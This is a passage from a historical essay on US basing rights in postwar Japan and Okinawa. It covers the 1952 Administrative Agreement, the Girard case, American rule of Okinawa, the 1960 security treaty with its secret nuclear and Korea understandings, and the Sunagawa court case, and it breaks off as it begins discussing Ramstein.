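The United States and Japan signed the *Administrative Agreement under Article III of the Security Treaty* ("The World and Japan" Database, 1952) on 28 February 1952, two months before the occupation ended. It was an early status of forces agreement, a treaty that sets the legal position of foreign troops, including which country's courts try them. Dean Rusk, who negotiated it for the State Department, had expected difficulties with both the Japanese and the Joint Chiefs, according to the department's *Memorandum of the Under Secretary's Meeting*.

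Under the final agreement, a joint committee of the two governments was to choose the sites the Americans would use. The draft that Dulles (1951) sent home a year earlier, in *The Consultant to the Secretary (Dulles) to the Secretary of State*, would have let them stay in the installations they already held and keep whatever they required. "The World and Japan" Database's *Exchanged Notes, Regarding Administrative Agreement under Article III of the Security Treaty* (1952) record Japan's position that the right to use requisitioned property ended with the occupation, and that the Americans would need Japan's agreement from then on. Adenauer had failed to get the Allies to accept the same principle for Berlin.

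The principle was weaker in practice than it sounds. The committee had 90 days after the peace treaty took effect to agree on the sites. According to a State Department report on the talks, the Japanese accepted that the Americans could keep using any site still in dispute after that. The Americans therefore lost nothing by delaying. They would have been under more pressure to agree if they had had to leave the disputed sites at the deadline.

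The same report describes another concession to appearances. The Japanese wanted to delete a detailed list of American rights from the agreement, but settled for moving it to the official minutes. They did better on military command. Dulles's draft would have put Japan's police reserve under an American commander if war broke out or threatened, but the published agreement only required the two governments to consult.

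Japan provided the sites free of charge and paid the equivalent of $155 million a year towards transport, services and supplies. The United States paid the other costs of its forces.

Criminal jurisdiction caused the most resentment. Under the 1952 agreement, only American military courts could try American troops, their civilian staff and their families for crimes committed anywhere in Japan. But the United States had also promised to offer Japan the same rules as its NATO allies once the NATO status of forces agreement came into force. The State Department (1953) noted that this would happen on 23 August 1953, so the United States was obliged to negotiate. The revised article took effect on 29 October, according to the UK Foreign Office's *Protocol on the Exercise of Criminal Jurisdiction* (1954), which made parallel arrangements for the United Nations forces in Japan. Like the 1951 clauses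 on West German trade, the promise depended on an outside event, and it also had a published model to follow in the NATO agreement.

Under the new rules, the United States had the first right to try offences committed on official duty and offences that harmed only Americans or American interests. Japan had the first right in all other cases. Either government could waive its right, and had to consider sympathetically any request from the other to do so.

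Japan then gave much of this back. On 28 October, the day before the revision took effect, the Japanese official Minoru Tsuda stated in a closed committee that Japan did not normally intend to use its first right to try Americans except in cases of material importance to Japan. The American government later called this a "unilateral policy statement", in a record released by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Even if the statement was unilateral, anyone who read only the published text would have overestimated how often Japanese courts would try Americans.

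### The Girard case

On 30 January 1957 William Girard, an American soldier, was guarding a machine gun on a firing range in Gunma prefecture, north-west of Tokyo. Japanese villagers had come onto the range to collect spent brass to sell as scrap. Girard fired an empty cartridge case from a grenade launcher and killed one of them, a woman named Naka Sakai.

Which country could try Girard depended on whether he had fired as part of his official duty. His commander certified that he had. The Japanese authorities replied that guarding a gun did not include shooting cartridge cases at villagers. The joint committee could not settle the question, and the 1953 rules did not provide a judge to decide it. In May the United States chose not to exercise its right to try him, though it still maintained that he had been on duty.

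Many Americans were outraged, and a federal judge in Washington blocked the handover. In July the Supreme Court reversed that order in *Wilson v. Girard*. It reasoned that a sovereign country may punish crimes on its own territory unless it has agreed not to, and that Japan had ceded only part of this jurisdiction to the United States. The Court thus treated American jurisdiction over American soldiers in Japan as granted by Japan.

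A Japanese court convicted Girard in November and gave him a suspended three-year sentence. He left for the United States within weeks. American diplomatic records published decades later show that the two governments had privately agreed before the trial that Japan would charge him with nothing worse than causing death by wounding, and that its prosecutors would recommend leniency. Japan tried him in open court, but the Americans got most of what they wanted from the result. The case shows that a host government can win a public dispute about jurisdiction after secretly conceding part of the outcome.

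### A cheap guarantee or an unequal independence

Japanese historians have disagreed about whether Yoshida made a good bargain, and Nakashima traces how their emphasis changed. In the 1960s, when the economy was booming, Masataka Kosaka and others presented the settlement as Yoshida's choice to put recovery before rearmament. By the 1990s, scholars such as Narahiko Toyoshita paid more attention to the freedom the Americans had won to use the bases.

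There is good evidence that Japan got its security cheaply. The peace treaty put no limits on its arms, industry or trade. Yoshida kept rearmament as slow as he could, and even his successor's government, which favoured rearmament, planned in 1955 for armed forces of only 200,000 by 1958. According to Aruga, American experts seemed to want 350,000 by 1962. The Americans had bases all over the country but could not get its government to adopt the policy they most wanted, so it was not a puppet government. It is harder to say how much of Japan's later growth came from low military spending, since the country also earned a great deal from American orders during the Korean War.

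The evidence of inequality is just as strong, and it came from the right as well as the left. Critics called the result "subordinate independence" (Japan Society, *Signing of US-Japan Security Treaty 1951*). Nobusuke Kishi, the conservative prime minister who negotiated the 1960 treaty, later said that under the old one the American military was "essentially occupying the whole of Japan" (quoted by Nakashima). Kishi was defending his own treaty, so he had a motive to make the earlier one look bad.

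The events between signature and ratification are more telling. Dulles had agreed with the British that a sovereign Japan would choose which Chinese government to make peace with, but American senators objected. In December 1951, with the occupation still in force, Dulles handed Yoshida a draft letter promising that Japan would deal with the Nationalists and not the Communists. According to Aruga, Dulles forced him to send it as written. The Senate approved the treaties in March 1952.

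These readings are compatible, because one is mostly about what Japan paid and the other about what it could decide. Yoshida gained the freedom to set domestic and economic policy but gave up control over how the bases were used and how long they would stay. That was a reasonable trade for a government that wanted American troops anyway, but a much worse one for any later government that did not.

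Foreign Minister Mamoru Shigemitsu went to Washington in August 1955 to ask for a more equal treaty. Dulles told him that the United States could promise to defend Japan only if Japan took on military duties beyond its own territory, and acknowledged that Japan's constitution and public opinion did not allow this. Japan could not meet this condition without abandoning a constitutional restriction that the Americans had helped to write. It also had no right to end the existing treaty.

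## Choosing what to keep: the whole government of Okinawa

In Okinawa the United States kept control of the whole government as well as the bases, so it had no sovereign host to bargain with over sites, courts or the use of its forces.

Okinawa is the largest of the Ryukyu Islands, a chain that runs from southern Japan towards Taiwan and was a separate kingdom until Japan absorbed it in the 1870s. American forces captured Okinawa between April and June 1945. Meskhishvili's *The Issue of Okinawa's Reversion to Japan* cites an estimate from the prefectural archives that one Okinawan in four died in the fighting. For the next few years the Americans had no clear plan for the island. Fisch's US Army history, *Military Government in the Ryukyu Islands, 1945-1950* (1988), describes a stagnant economy and an army that gave little priority to its own bases or to rebuilding the island. The communist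 victory in China changed that, and in 1950 the Americans began building permanent bases on a large scale.

### Article 3 and residual sovereignty

In Article 3 of the peace treaty (text from "The World and Japan" Database), Japan agreed in advance to any American proposal to place the islands under United Nations trusteeship, with the United States as the only administering authority. A trustee governed a territory under UN supervision and was supposed to prepare it for self-government or independence. The article also allowed the United States to exercise full powers of government over the islands until it had made such a proposal and the UN had acted on it.

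In *John Foster Dulles's Speech at the San Francisco Peace Conference*, Dulles (1951) told the delegates that several Allies had wanted Japan to give up the islands to the United States, while others had wanted Japan to have them back completely. He offered "residual sovereignty", a phrase that does not appear in the treaty, as the best formula given that division.

The American government was divided too. *The U.S. Military Bases in Okinawa and Japan-U.S. Security Arrangements, 1945–1951* (Ikemiyagi, 2019) recounts that in December 1950 Acheson proposed leaving the islands under Japanese sovereignty and taking only base rights. The Defense Department refused because this would have limited its use of the bases. Yoshida made a similar offer the next month, with a long lease like the one Britain had given the United States for bases in Bermuda, and Dulles turned it down. But Dulles did not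 want to annex the islands either. The United States had renounced territorial gains in the Atlantic Charter of 1941, and he thought that taking Okinawa would make other countries suspicious of American aims in East Asia. His formula avoided annexation but gave the military full control. The United States could therefore have kept its bases in 1951 without governing the islands, as Japan had offered.

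Japan's title to the islands had some value. Colm, Hayes and Yager (1972), in *The Reversion of Okinawa*, a study for the State Department, take this title to mean that the United States could transfer its powers over the islands only to Japan. In 1954 a court reaffirmed that Okinawans were Japanese nationals, according to the *Chronology*. But Washington did not always treat the title as secure. In August 1956, while Japan was negotiating with the Soviet Union over the Kurile Islands to its north, Dulles warned Shigemitsu that if Japan conceded sovereignty over the Kuriles, the United States would claim sovereignty over Okinawa. He repeated the warning at a press conference.

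### Rule without an end date

Article 3 set no deadline for proposing a trusteeship, and the United States never proposed one. Dulles told a Senate committee in 1951 that the State Department wanted trusteeship as an "option". He had reason not to use it, because he feared the UN might reject the proposal and because a trustee would have had to answer to the UN for how it governed. Until it applied, the United States could govern Okinawa with full powers and without UN supervision.

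The interim arrangement was thus better for the United States than the permanent one meant to replace it. The clause that let American forces keep disputed sites on the mainland had the same fault. Anyone drafting a temporary power should either make sure its holder would prefer what comes next or set a date when the power expires.

The United States returned the Amami islands, the northernmost group it governed, at the end of 1953. When Dulles announced the return, he said the United States would keep the rest "so long as conditions of threat and tension exist in the Far East". American officials repeated this justification into the Johnson administration. It was a weak condition, because only the United States could decide when it had been met, and there was always some tension in the region to cite.

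Even a president who was willing to return the islands might not do it. In April 1958 Dulles suggested to Eisenhower that the United States give Okinawa back and challenge the Soviet Union to do the same with the Kuriles. Eisenhower agreed but wanted a study from the Joint Chiefs before committing himself. He was in effect asking the main users of American authority on the island whether they still needed it. The *Chronology* records that their report reached him in November 1959 and strongly opposed anything that would weaken that authority, and that he then dropped the idea.

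### The High Commissioner and the local government

The islands had two levels of government. The US Civil Administration held final authority, and from 1952 an Okinawan body called the Government of the Ryukyu Islands did much of the daily work under it. Fisch notes that when the Americans replaced their military government with a civil one in December 1950, the titles changed but the leading officials were still military officers with the same duties.

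Federal Register's *Executive Order 10713* (1957) contains the rules that Eisenhower issued that June. Voters elected a legislature of 29 members every two years, as well as their mayors. A chief executive, who had to be a Ryukyuan, ran the local government, but the High Commissioner appointed him. The High Commissioner was himself a serving American officer, whom the Secretary of Defense chose with the president's approval. He could do the following:

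- veto any bill, or annul any law within 45 days of its enactment;
- remove any public official;
- issue laws of his own if he thought his mission required them;
- move a case from a local court to an American one at any point before final judgment if he decided that it was particularly important to American security, property or interests;
- take over full authority if this appeared "mandatory for security reasons".

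The order let the High Commissioner use the veto and the power of removal in non-military matters too, whenever he considered the direct or indirect effect on security, foreign relations or American interests important. The interests of private American citizens counted too, so a law that cost an American company money might have qualified. The last power on the list closely resembles paragraph 3 of West Germany's Occupation Statute, which the Allies had given up two years before Eisenhower signed the Okinawan order.

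Officials had considered tighter limits. The U.S. State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1952–1954, China and Japan, Volume XIV* includes a draft under which the American governor would have needed the Secretary of Defense's approval before using these powers, except in emergencies. In *The Secretary of Defense (Wilson) to the Secretary of State*, Wilson (1954) sent over a later draft for signature that required only a prompt report afterwards. That draft provided for an elected chief executive, and under its supplementary instructions the governor was to rely on advice where he could and remove officials only if they seriously threatened his mission. The 1957 order kept the reporting rule but dropped the elected executive.

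A letter published by the State Department shows that Dulles had wanted a public order that would serve as a "bill of rights" for the Ryukyuan people. The order required the High Commissioner to preserve free speech, assembly, a free press and due process. These promises had some effect. Wurfel (1962), in *Okinawa*, reports that three local judges ruled in 1959 that an American ordinance on registering trade unions conflicted with the order, and the Americans later repealed the ordinance. But an American court could review any local judgment about what the order meant, so the administration's own courts made the final decision about the limits on its power.

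### Land seizures and the protests of 1956

The flat ground that suited airfields was also the best farmland. According to Fisch, American military reservations covered over 17 percent of Okinawa in 1950 and 26 percent by 1954, after the Korean War increased demand. The army also banned Okinawan buildings within a mile of its larger barracks and family housing, on the theory that a mosquito could not fly that far. In one heavily farmed district, more than half the cultivated land lay within that distance.

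At first the army paid nothing because it held that it had taken the land as an act of war. The Joint Chiefs agreed in October 1950 to pay rent. Officials then valued 39,000 acres at about $10 million and offered owners 6 percent of the value a year, or roughly $15 an acre, on twenty-year leases. Very few signed. The Americans raised the valuation by 60 percent, and the owners refused again.

The owners were holding out for more money, but they also valued family land because it connected them to their ancestors and gave them standing in the village. Farmers usually owned several small plots some distance apart, so that a typhoon was less likely to ruin all of them. A plot that looked trivial to an American surveyor could be a family's only good one. Fisch, who is generally sympathetic to the administration, thinks the Americans never understood this. They took cropland near the town of Koza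 for a golf course and were surprised that the former owners, who could earn more by working on the course than by farming, were bitter.

The Americans could get land without the owners' agreement. Under Wilson's draft, if an owner would not sell or lease on terms the Americans thought reasonable, the local government was to condemn the land and hand it over. Okinawan officials would thus have taken land from Okinawan farmers for the bases, though the Americans could also act directly. Meskhishvili records forced seizures in several areas in 1955.

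That October a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives held hearings in Naha, the capital. Its Price Report, published on 13 June 1956, recommended paying owners a lump sum equal to the value of their land. Many owners saw this as a forced sale. Protest rallies began the next day and continued until 8 July, and the *Chronology* puts attendance at one-sixth of the population. The entire legislature and the American-appointed chief executive threatened to resign.

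The dispute took another two years to settle. In April 1958 the High Commissioner, Lieutenant General James Moore, said that the United States would reconsider the lump sums, and in July he announced a new system of rents instead. Wurfel reports that landowners received more than $17 million in rent between the elections of March 1958 and November 1960. Over the same period, the vote for the left-wing Okinawa People's Party, which had campaigned on the land issue, fell from nearly 28 percent to less than 17 percent, even counting its Socialist allies. Its vote fell most sharply in the two districts where landowners had been paid the most. Better rents reduced some of the political anger, but the campaign for return to Japan continued to grow.

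### How the Americans removed a mayor

On 25 December 1956, Naha elected Senaga Kamejiro mayor with a third of the vote. He was president of the People's Party, which the *Chronology* calls the island's Communist party. Wurfel says only that its leaders privately implied some members were Communists. The American government was embarrassed that its opponent had won a fair election, and the CIA began giving money to conservative politicians.

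The city council passed a vote of no confidence in Senaga on 17 June 1957, but his party doubled its seats at the municipal election on 4 August. Two-thirds of the council had to be present to remove him, and his supporters now had enough seats to block his removal by staying away. On 24 November Moore changed the rules so that a simple majority was enough. The council removed Senaga the next day by 16 votes to 10.

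Moore could have dismissed Senaga outright under the order Eisenhower had signed in June. Having the elected council remove him looked better, but it may have done more damage. A dismissal would have removed one mayor, but rewriting the rules after Moore's side had lost an election under them gave voters reason to think that no local election would count if the Americans disliked the result.

In January 1958 Naha elected Kaneshi Saichi, a Socialist who was not much friendlier to the Americans, and two months later the People's Party won its 28 percent of the legislative vote. The test in Wilson's instructions was a serious threat to the military mission, and it is hard to see how a mayor who had won only a third of the vote and had no authority over the bases posed one. Moore settled a fight in city politics with a power that the United States justified on security grounds.

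### The American case

American officials defended their rule mainly on strategic grounds, and the bases were valuable. By 1968 the United States had more than 100 installations and other facilities on Okinawa, which had cost about $1 billion, according to Colm and colleagues. American bombers flew from there during the Korean and Vietnam Wars without needing a host government's permission. Many officers told Wurfel's contemporaries that applying the rules for mainland bases to Okinawa would make its bases so much less useful that it would make more sense to withdraw. That was a prediction, and as early as 1950 Acheson's State Department had thought base rights might be enough.

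They also pointed to the economy. Congress approved about $74 million for military construction in fiscal year 1950, and thousands of Okinawans found work on the projects. The island got better roads, harbours and water supplies, and local building firms grew by winning base contracts. Living standards were far higher than in 1945, but Okinawans compared themselves with the rest of Japan. In 1957 real income per head was $166, against a Japanese average of $250, though two Japanese prefectures were poorer than Okinawa. In 1959 Okinawan employees of the American forces earned an average of $52 a month, and base workers in Japan earned 55 percent more.

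The administration could have narrowed the gap faster if Washington had given it more money. In fiscal years 1956 to 1959, the Bureau of the Budget allowed between 44 and 69 percent of what the army thought it needed for its programmes in the islands. The administration also limited how much Japan could help. For fiscal year 1962, the local government listed projects worth $19 million for Japan to support. The Americans selected those with little political appeal and forwarded a request for $2.6 million. Tokyo offered $8.6 million, but the final amount was $2.6 million. Lieutenant General Paul Caraway, then High Commissioner, feared that Japan would use aid to undermine the American position. To protect its control, the United States kept Okinawans from receiving $6 million that Japan was willing to give them.

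Self-government developed slowly. In 1962 President Kennedy allowed the legislature to nominate the chief executive and said that he was restating the High Commissioner's veto "to emphasize its restricted purposes", but his amending order kept the powers to veto bills, annul laws and remove officials. *Executive Order 11263* (Johnson, 1965) let the legislature elect the chief executive, and *Executive Order 11395* (Johnson, 1968) gave that right to the voters. Both of Johnson's orders let the High Commissioner appoint a chief executive if there was no election within what he considered a reasonable time.

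The Americans had a practical reason to go slowly. In the first direct election, in November 1968, Okinawans chose Yara Chobyo, who had campaigned for immediate return to Japan. The administration had promised to develop democratic government in a place where most voters wanted American rule to end, so it could not both fully keep that promise and stay in charge.

### What Okinawans wanted

Wurfel found that almost all Okinawans in the early 1960s wanted to rejoin Japan. A party that wanted a separate Ryukyuan nation won 1.19 percent of the vote in 1960. On 1 February 1962 the legislature appealed unanimously for return to Japan and sent the appeal to all 104 members of the United Nations, citing the UN's 1960 declaration on the independence of colonial peoples. The relatively pro-American party held 22 of the 29 seats at the time, so the appeal had support beyond the radical left. A month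 later Caraway told the press that Okinawans' right of self-determination could be considered adequately assured as things stood.

Most Okinawans did not want all the American forces to leave at once, because they thought that would ruin the economy. Some of their leaders were considering a special agreement that would have given the United States more freedom to use its bases on Okinawa than it had on the mainland. This weakens the American case considerably, because it suggests that Okinawans might have accepted the bases under Japanese rule, at least in 1962. They objected most consistently to being governed by a foreign army.

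They also objected to American military justice. In 1953 Japan had won a limited right to try American soldiers, but that right did not extend to Okinawa. Under the 1957 order, Okinawan courts had no criminal jurisdiction over American troops, officials or their non-Ryukyuan family members. *The Politics of Extraterritoriality in Post-Occupation Japan and U.S.-Occupied Okinawa, 1952-1972* (Inoue, 2021) contrasts the protests in the two places. Mainland protesters mostly appealed to national sovereignty. Okinawans could not easily do that, and by the mid-1950s they were appealing to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights.

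The worst outbreak came on the night of 19–20 December 1970 in Koza, a town next to Kadena air base. After an American driver hit an Okinawan pedestrian, a crowd attacked and burned dozens of American cars. The United States had agreed a year earlier to return the islands in 1972, so the rioters were not simply demanding return. Inoue treats the riot as part of the long protest against American military justice.

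### Whether Okinawa paid for the mainland's independence

In 1959 Kaneshi, the mayor elected after Senaga's removal, told a visiting Japanese mayor that Japan had "pawned Okinawa in return for independence". Many Okinawans have since made the same charge.

The 1952 settlement was partly an exchange, in which mainland Japan regained its sovereignty and Okinawa stayed under American rule. When Acheson and the Secretary of Defense agreed in September 1950 to seek a peace treaty, one of their terms was "exclusive strategic control of the Ryukyu Islands". The military would probably have blocked a treaty without it. Yoshida did not volunteer this exchange, since he had tried to keep the islands Japanese by offering a lease. The mainland also still had to host American bases.

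Japan gave away Okinawan landowners' claims to compensation. Fisch notes that the peace treaty freed the United States from liability for land it had used without payment before 1950. Congress eventually approved about $21 million for the owners anyway, as a "debt of honor".

The charge fits the later 1950s and the 1960s better. Inoue finds that the Eisenhower administration calmed the conflict on the mainland by reducing US forces there, and that most of the bases moved to Okinawa. In 1960 the United States decided to put nuclear-armed Mace missiles on Okinawa, and in March 1961 the Okinawan legislature unanimously demanded that construction of the launch sites stop. The Japanese government refused to have nuclear weapons on its soil, but when Prime Minister Hayato Ikeda was asked in the Diet what he would do about those on Okinawa, he answered that it was America's business.

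According to Wurfel, the more candid Japanese officials admitted in private that nuclear bases on Okinawa relieved the pressure to accept them on the main islands. Japan also earned about $75 million a year in Okinawa, nearly a seventh of its dollar income. Ikeda did not ask Kennedy to return the islands when they met in 1961. The Japanese government may not have designed the arrangement, but by then it knew it was benefiting and did little to change it.

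Japan agreed to American rule over Okinawa by signing the peace treaty, but Okinawans never consented to it. They had no seats in the Diet that approved the treaty, and their own legislature could not amend Article 3. West Berliners had the Soviet Union to fear if the Allies left, whereas Okinawa would have been an ordinary part of Japan without American rule, and its representatives repeatedly asked for that.

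## Setting rules for the use of the bases

The 1960 security treaty, which is still in force, gave Japan a say over some uses of the American bases, which the 1951 treaty had denied it. It provides more than sixty years of evidence about a host country's attempts to control forces that an occupier left behind.

### What changed in 1960

When Shigemitsu asked Dulles for a more equal treaty in 1955, he also proposed that American forces leave Japan, according to Nakashima. Japanese diplomats then considered a mutual defence pact like NATO's but dropped the idea because they feared a public backlash. They decided to seek a treaty that covered only territory under Japanese administration, which they could reconcile with the constitution. Japan would not have to send troops abroad, and would in effect provide bases in exchange for American protection.

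Kishi and the American Secretary of State, Christian Herter, signed the *Treaty of Mutual Cooperation and Security* (1960) in Washington on 19 January 1960. It differed from the old treaty in several ways:

- The United States accepted a duty to defend Japan. Under Article V, each country undertakes to act against an armed attack on either of them in territory that Japan administers.
- American forces lost the power to help put down riots.
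- Japan no longer needed American consent to offer bases to another country.
- After ten years, either government could give notice, and the treaty would end one year later.

*Treaty of Cooperation and Security with Japan* (1960), the explanation sent to American senators, is too generous in presenting the result as a partnership based on "mutual confidence" and sovereign equality, because the United States could still use the bases for the security of the whole Far East. The new duty to defend also did not cover Okinawa, since Japan did not administer it. In a separate minute, the two governments promised only to consult if someone attacked the islands.

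The right to give notice was probably Japan's biggest gain, because it removed the American veto over ending the treaty. Since June 1970 a Japanese government has been able to end the legal basis for the bases with a year's notice, though none has done so. But a host can't easily use this right to stop one mission or one shipment of weapons, because it would have to give up the whole alliance. For individual decisions, Japan had to rely on prior consultation, the American commitment to consult it before certain deployments and combat uses of the bases.

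### What the Americans had to ask about

The undertaking is not in the treaty itself. Kishi and Herter (1960), in *Exchanged Notes, Regarding the Implementation of Article VI*, agreed on the day of signing that the United States would consult Japan before doing any of the following:

- making major changes in the deployment of its forces into Japan;
- making major changes in their equipment;
- using bases in Japan for combat operations undertaken from Japan, other than operations under Article V.

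The exception for Article V makes sense, since few hosts under attack would want their defenders to wait for consultations. The word "major" is more of a problem because Japanese governments have taken it to mean roughly an army division, an air force unit of similar size or a naval task force. The United States could therefore bring in several thousand soldiers without consulting Japan. A declassified American outline published by the National Security Archive is more specific about equipment, listing nuclear weapons, intermediate-range and long-range missiles, and the construction of bases for them.

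Under the outline, the Americans did not have to consult Tokyo before using the bases for logistics or transferring forces out of Japan. During the Vietnam War they therefore repaired equipment, stored supplies and treated their wounded in mainland Japan without consultation. Aircraft carriers based at Yokosuka took part in the wars against Iraq in 1991 and 2003. Japanese governments have held that an operation is undertaken from Japan only if forces go directly from a base there into combat. Consultation is therefore not required for much of what a modern navy does, including operations by ships that receive their combat orders at sea.

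The notes required the Americans to consult Japan but not to accept its answer. Kishi got a separate assurance from Eisenhower, in their joint communiqué, that the United States had "no intention of acting in a manner contrary to the wishes" of the Japanese government on these matters. Japanese governments have treated this as giving them a veto. An American president would have found it hard to break the promise openly, but it was still only one president's statement of intention, and the two governments could have put it in the notes.

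The procedure also depended on the Americans to start it, because the Japanese government held that prior consultation begins with a request from Washington. Japan could raise any worry under the treaty's general clause on consultation, but it usually could not know whether a particular ship carried nuclear weapons, and the US Navy would neither confirm nor deny it.

### Why a better treaty caused bigger protests

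The new treaty improved on the old one in almost every respect, yet it led to the largest protests in Japan's postwar history. One reason is that many Japanese had disliked the 1951 treaty but never had a practical chance to stop it, and the revision required the Diet to approve the bases again after eight years of independence. Opponents feared that the bases would draw Japan into an American war. In May 1960 the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane, and the public learned that aircraft of the same type were flying from Atsugi, near Tokyo.

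Kishi himself was another reason. He had been a minister in the cabinet that declared war on the United States in 1941, and the Americans had imprisoned him for three years as a suspected war criminal. On 19 May 1960 Socialist members sat in the corridors of the Diet to stop the speaker from reaching his chair. Kishi's party called in police to carry them out, and shortly after midnight its members approved the treaty with the opposition absent. Under the constitution, the treaty would take effect in Japanese law thirty days later even if the upper house never voted.

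The protests had been mainly about the bases, but after that night they were also about parliamentary democracy. On 10 June a crowd at Tokyo's airport trapped Eisenhower's press secretary in his car, and American marines rescued him by helicopter. A student, Michiko Kanba, died on 15 June when demonstrators fought police in the Diet grounds. The next day Kishi called off a planned visit by Eisenhower. Hundreds of thousands of people stood around the Diet on the night of 18 June as the thirty days ran out. The two governments exchanged ratifications on 23 June, and Kishi announced his resignation the same day.

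The conservatives won a comfortable majority in November under Ikeda, who talked mostly about doubling incomes. So the protests don't show that most voters wanted the Americans gone. Many seem to have objected more to how Kishi had obtained consent. The protests still affected the bases for decades, because they made Japanese leaders very reluctant to argue about the bases in public again. Unfortunately, that reluctance also gave both governments a reason to keep the hardest questions secret.

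### The secret exceptions

Before Kishi signed the treaty, his government agreed in private to limit its rule on consultation. On 6 January 1960 his foreign minister, Aiichiro Fujiyama, and the American ambassador, Douglas MacArthur II, a nephew of the general, initialled a confidential record of discussion. They agreed that prior consultation would not affect "present procedures" for the entry of American warships and aircraft. American ships already carried nuclear weapons into Japanese ports under those procedures. Washington concluded that they could continue to do so, and that it had to consult Japan only before putting nuclear weapons on land.

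Japanese ministers told the Diet that even a visiting ship with nuclear weapons on board would require consultation, and that no such ship could have come because the Americans had never requested consultation. In April 1963 the American ambassador, Edwin Reischauer, went over the record with Foreign Minister Masayoshi Ohira, who privately accepted the American interpretation that such visits did not require consultation. The government's public position did not change, and it continued to treat the lack of requests as evidence that Japan was free of nuclear weapons. The Americans had made no requests because they had decided that the rule did not apply to visiting ships.

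Kishi made another secret concession about war in Korea. Nakashima describes it as given in exchange for American agreement to the revised treaty. If North Korea attacked the United Nations forces in the South again, American forces could launch combat operations from Japan immediately. The military argument for this is decent, because a few hours could have mattered a great deal. But the government was telling the public that it would have a say over this kind of operation.

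Prime Minister Eisaku Sato tried to end the Korean exception when he negotiated the return of Okinawa. The Americans at first wanted complete freedom to use the Okinawan bases for fighting in Korea, Taiwan or Vietnam. Japan's foreign ministry insisted that the 1960 rules apply to Okinawa as they did to the mainland. Nakashima reports that the Americans found its legal argument difficult to answer, and they gave way. In return, Sato publicly acknowledged in a November 1969 communiqué with President Richard Nixon that Japan shared responsibility for security in the region, and his government accepted that it would let the Americans use the bases for combat in South Korea and Taiwan if necessary. This was a better way to handle the problem, because voters could at least see what their government was likely to agree to.

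Sato and Nixon handled nuclear weapons differently, through a secret minute. Sato had told the Diet in 1967 that Japan would not possess nuclear weapons, make them or allow them into the country. Washington was prepared to remove its weapons from Okinawa, but the American military resisted so strongly in the autumn of 1969 that the talks nearly broke down. Under the minute the two leaders then signed, the United States would remove the weapons before the islands returned to Japan but could bring them back in a "great emergency", after prior consultation. Japan promised that, when consulted, it would meet the request without delay.

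The minute kept the formal requirement for prior consultation but made it pointless, because Japan had already promised to say yes. The minute would also have been awkward to enforce. Sato took his copy home and seems not to have told his successors about it. Kei Wakaizumi, the academic who negotiated it for him, described it in a 1994 book, but Japanese governments continued to deny that it existed.

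### What the inquiry of 2010 found

In September 2009, after a change of government, Foreign Minister Katsuya Okada ordered his officials to search the ministry's files for the secret agreements. That December, Sato's family produced his copy of the 1969 minute. A panel of historians and other scholars under Shinichi Kitaoka issued its report on 9 March 2010.

The panel found that the two governments had a tacit agreement about nuclear-armed ships. It thought each side knew that the other interpreted the 1960 record differently, and that both chose not to settle the matter. Japanese officials briefed successive prime ministers and foreign ministers on the problem while those ministers gave misleading answers in the Diet. The panel also confirmed the Korean exception, although it thought that Sato's public statements in 1969 had largely replaced it.

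The panel judged the Okinawan minute less harshly. It accepted that the document was genuine but doubted that it counted as a secret agreement, partly because Sato had not passed it on and partly because he had already conceded something similar, more vaguely, in the communiqué. This seems too lenient, because the Americans also had a signed copy and in an emergency could have shown it to a prime minister who had never heard of it. The panel also complained that important documents were missing from the files, so its account may be incomplete.

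By then the dispute over ships had lost most of its practical importance, because President George H. W. Bush had ordered tactical nuclear weapons off American surface ships in 1991. His order ended the visits by nuclear-armed ships that the Japanese rule had failed to prevent.

### Whether formal consultation has ever happened

Japanese governments have said repeatedly that formal prior consultation has never taken place. The secret records that came out after 2009 are consistent with this and help explain it, because they show how the two governments arranged matters so that the Americans would rarely have to consult Japan.

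The rule may still have had some effect. The United States did not base nuclear weapons on land in mainland Japan, and it flew its bombing missions over Vietnam from Okinawa, Guam and Thailand. Asking Japan would have embarrassed both governments and might have brought another crisis like that of 1960, so American planners had good reason to use other places. This restraint mattered to people on the mainland, but much less to Okinawans, who lived beside bases that the rule did not cover until 1972.

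A rule that relies on the holder to report its own intentions needs an independent way to find out when a report was due. Tokyo had no inspectors on American ships. Anyone judging a similar rule should look at what the holder did near the limits of the rule and whether anyone outside its forces could check, because a lack of reports does not prove that the holder complied.

### The Sunagawa case

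A host country's courts might refuse a use of the bases that its government would allow. Japanese judges got an early chance to do this after a protest at Tachikawa air base. On 8 July 1957, demonstrators opposed to extending the runway into the town of Sunagawa, west of Tokyo, broke down a fence and went a few metres inside the base. Prosecutors charged seven of them under a special law on American bases that carried heavier penalties than ordinary trespass.

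On 30 March 1959 the Tokyo District Court acquitted them. Judge Akio Date reasoned that Article 9 of the constitution prohibited Japan from maintaining "war potential", and that the government had violated it by inviting American forces that could involve Japan in a war elsewhere. If he was right, neither the special law nor the bases had a valid legal foundation.

The two governments were then negotiating the new treaty. Ambassador MacArthur saw Fujiyama the next morning and urged him to skip the high court and appeal directly to the Supreme Court. The prosecutors did so. American telegrams that researchers have found since 2008 show that MacArthur also spoke to the chief justice, Kotaro Tanaka, who would preside over the appeal. Tanaka told him in April that the case had priority. That summer Tanaka told another American diplomat that the judgment would probably come in December, and that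 he hoped the court would avoid minority opinions that might unsettle the public.

The court reversed the acquittals on 16 December 1959, with all the judges agreeing on the result. It held that "war potential" meant forces under Japan's own command, so foreign troops did not count. It also held that the security treaty was so political that judges should leave its constitutionality to the cabinet, the Diet and ultimately the voters, unless it was obviously unconstitutional. Kishi signed the new treaty five weeks later.

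The telegrams don't prove that American pressure changed the outcome. The ruling is a plausible reading of Article 9, and fourteen other judges took part. In 2024 a Tokyo court rejected a claim for damages by former defendants and relatives. It found that Tanaka had met the ambassador, but not that he had disclosed the substance of the court's deliberations. Still, a chief justice should not discuss the timing of a case, or his hopes for it, with a government that has a large interest in the result. The defendants and their lawyers did not know about these conversations. The case weakens the argument that domestic courts can check retained forces, because the holder had private access to the chief justice and the judges then largely removed themselves from such disputes.

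### The Ramstein ruling

In July 2025 German judges considered the narrower question of whether Germany had to do more to make sure that the Americans used Ramstein air base lawfully. The base, in the south-west of the country, relays signals between American drone operators and drones over other continents. In August 2012 an American drone strike killed two members of a Yemeni family in the village of Khashamer. Their relatives brought the case, but did not ask the courts to declare the base illegal.

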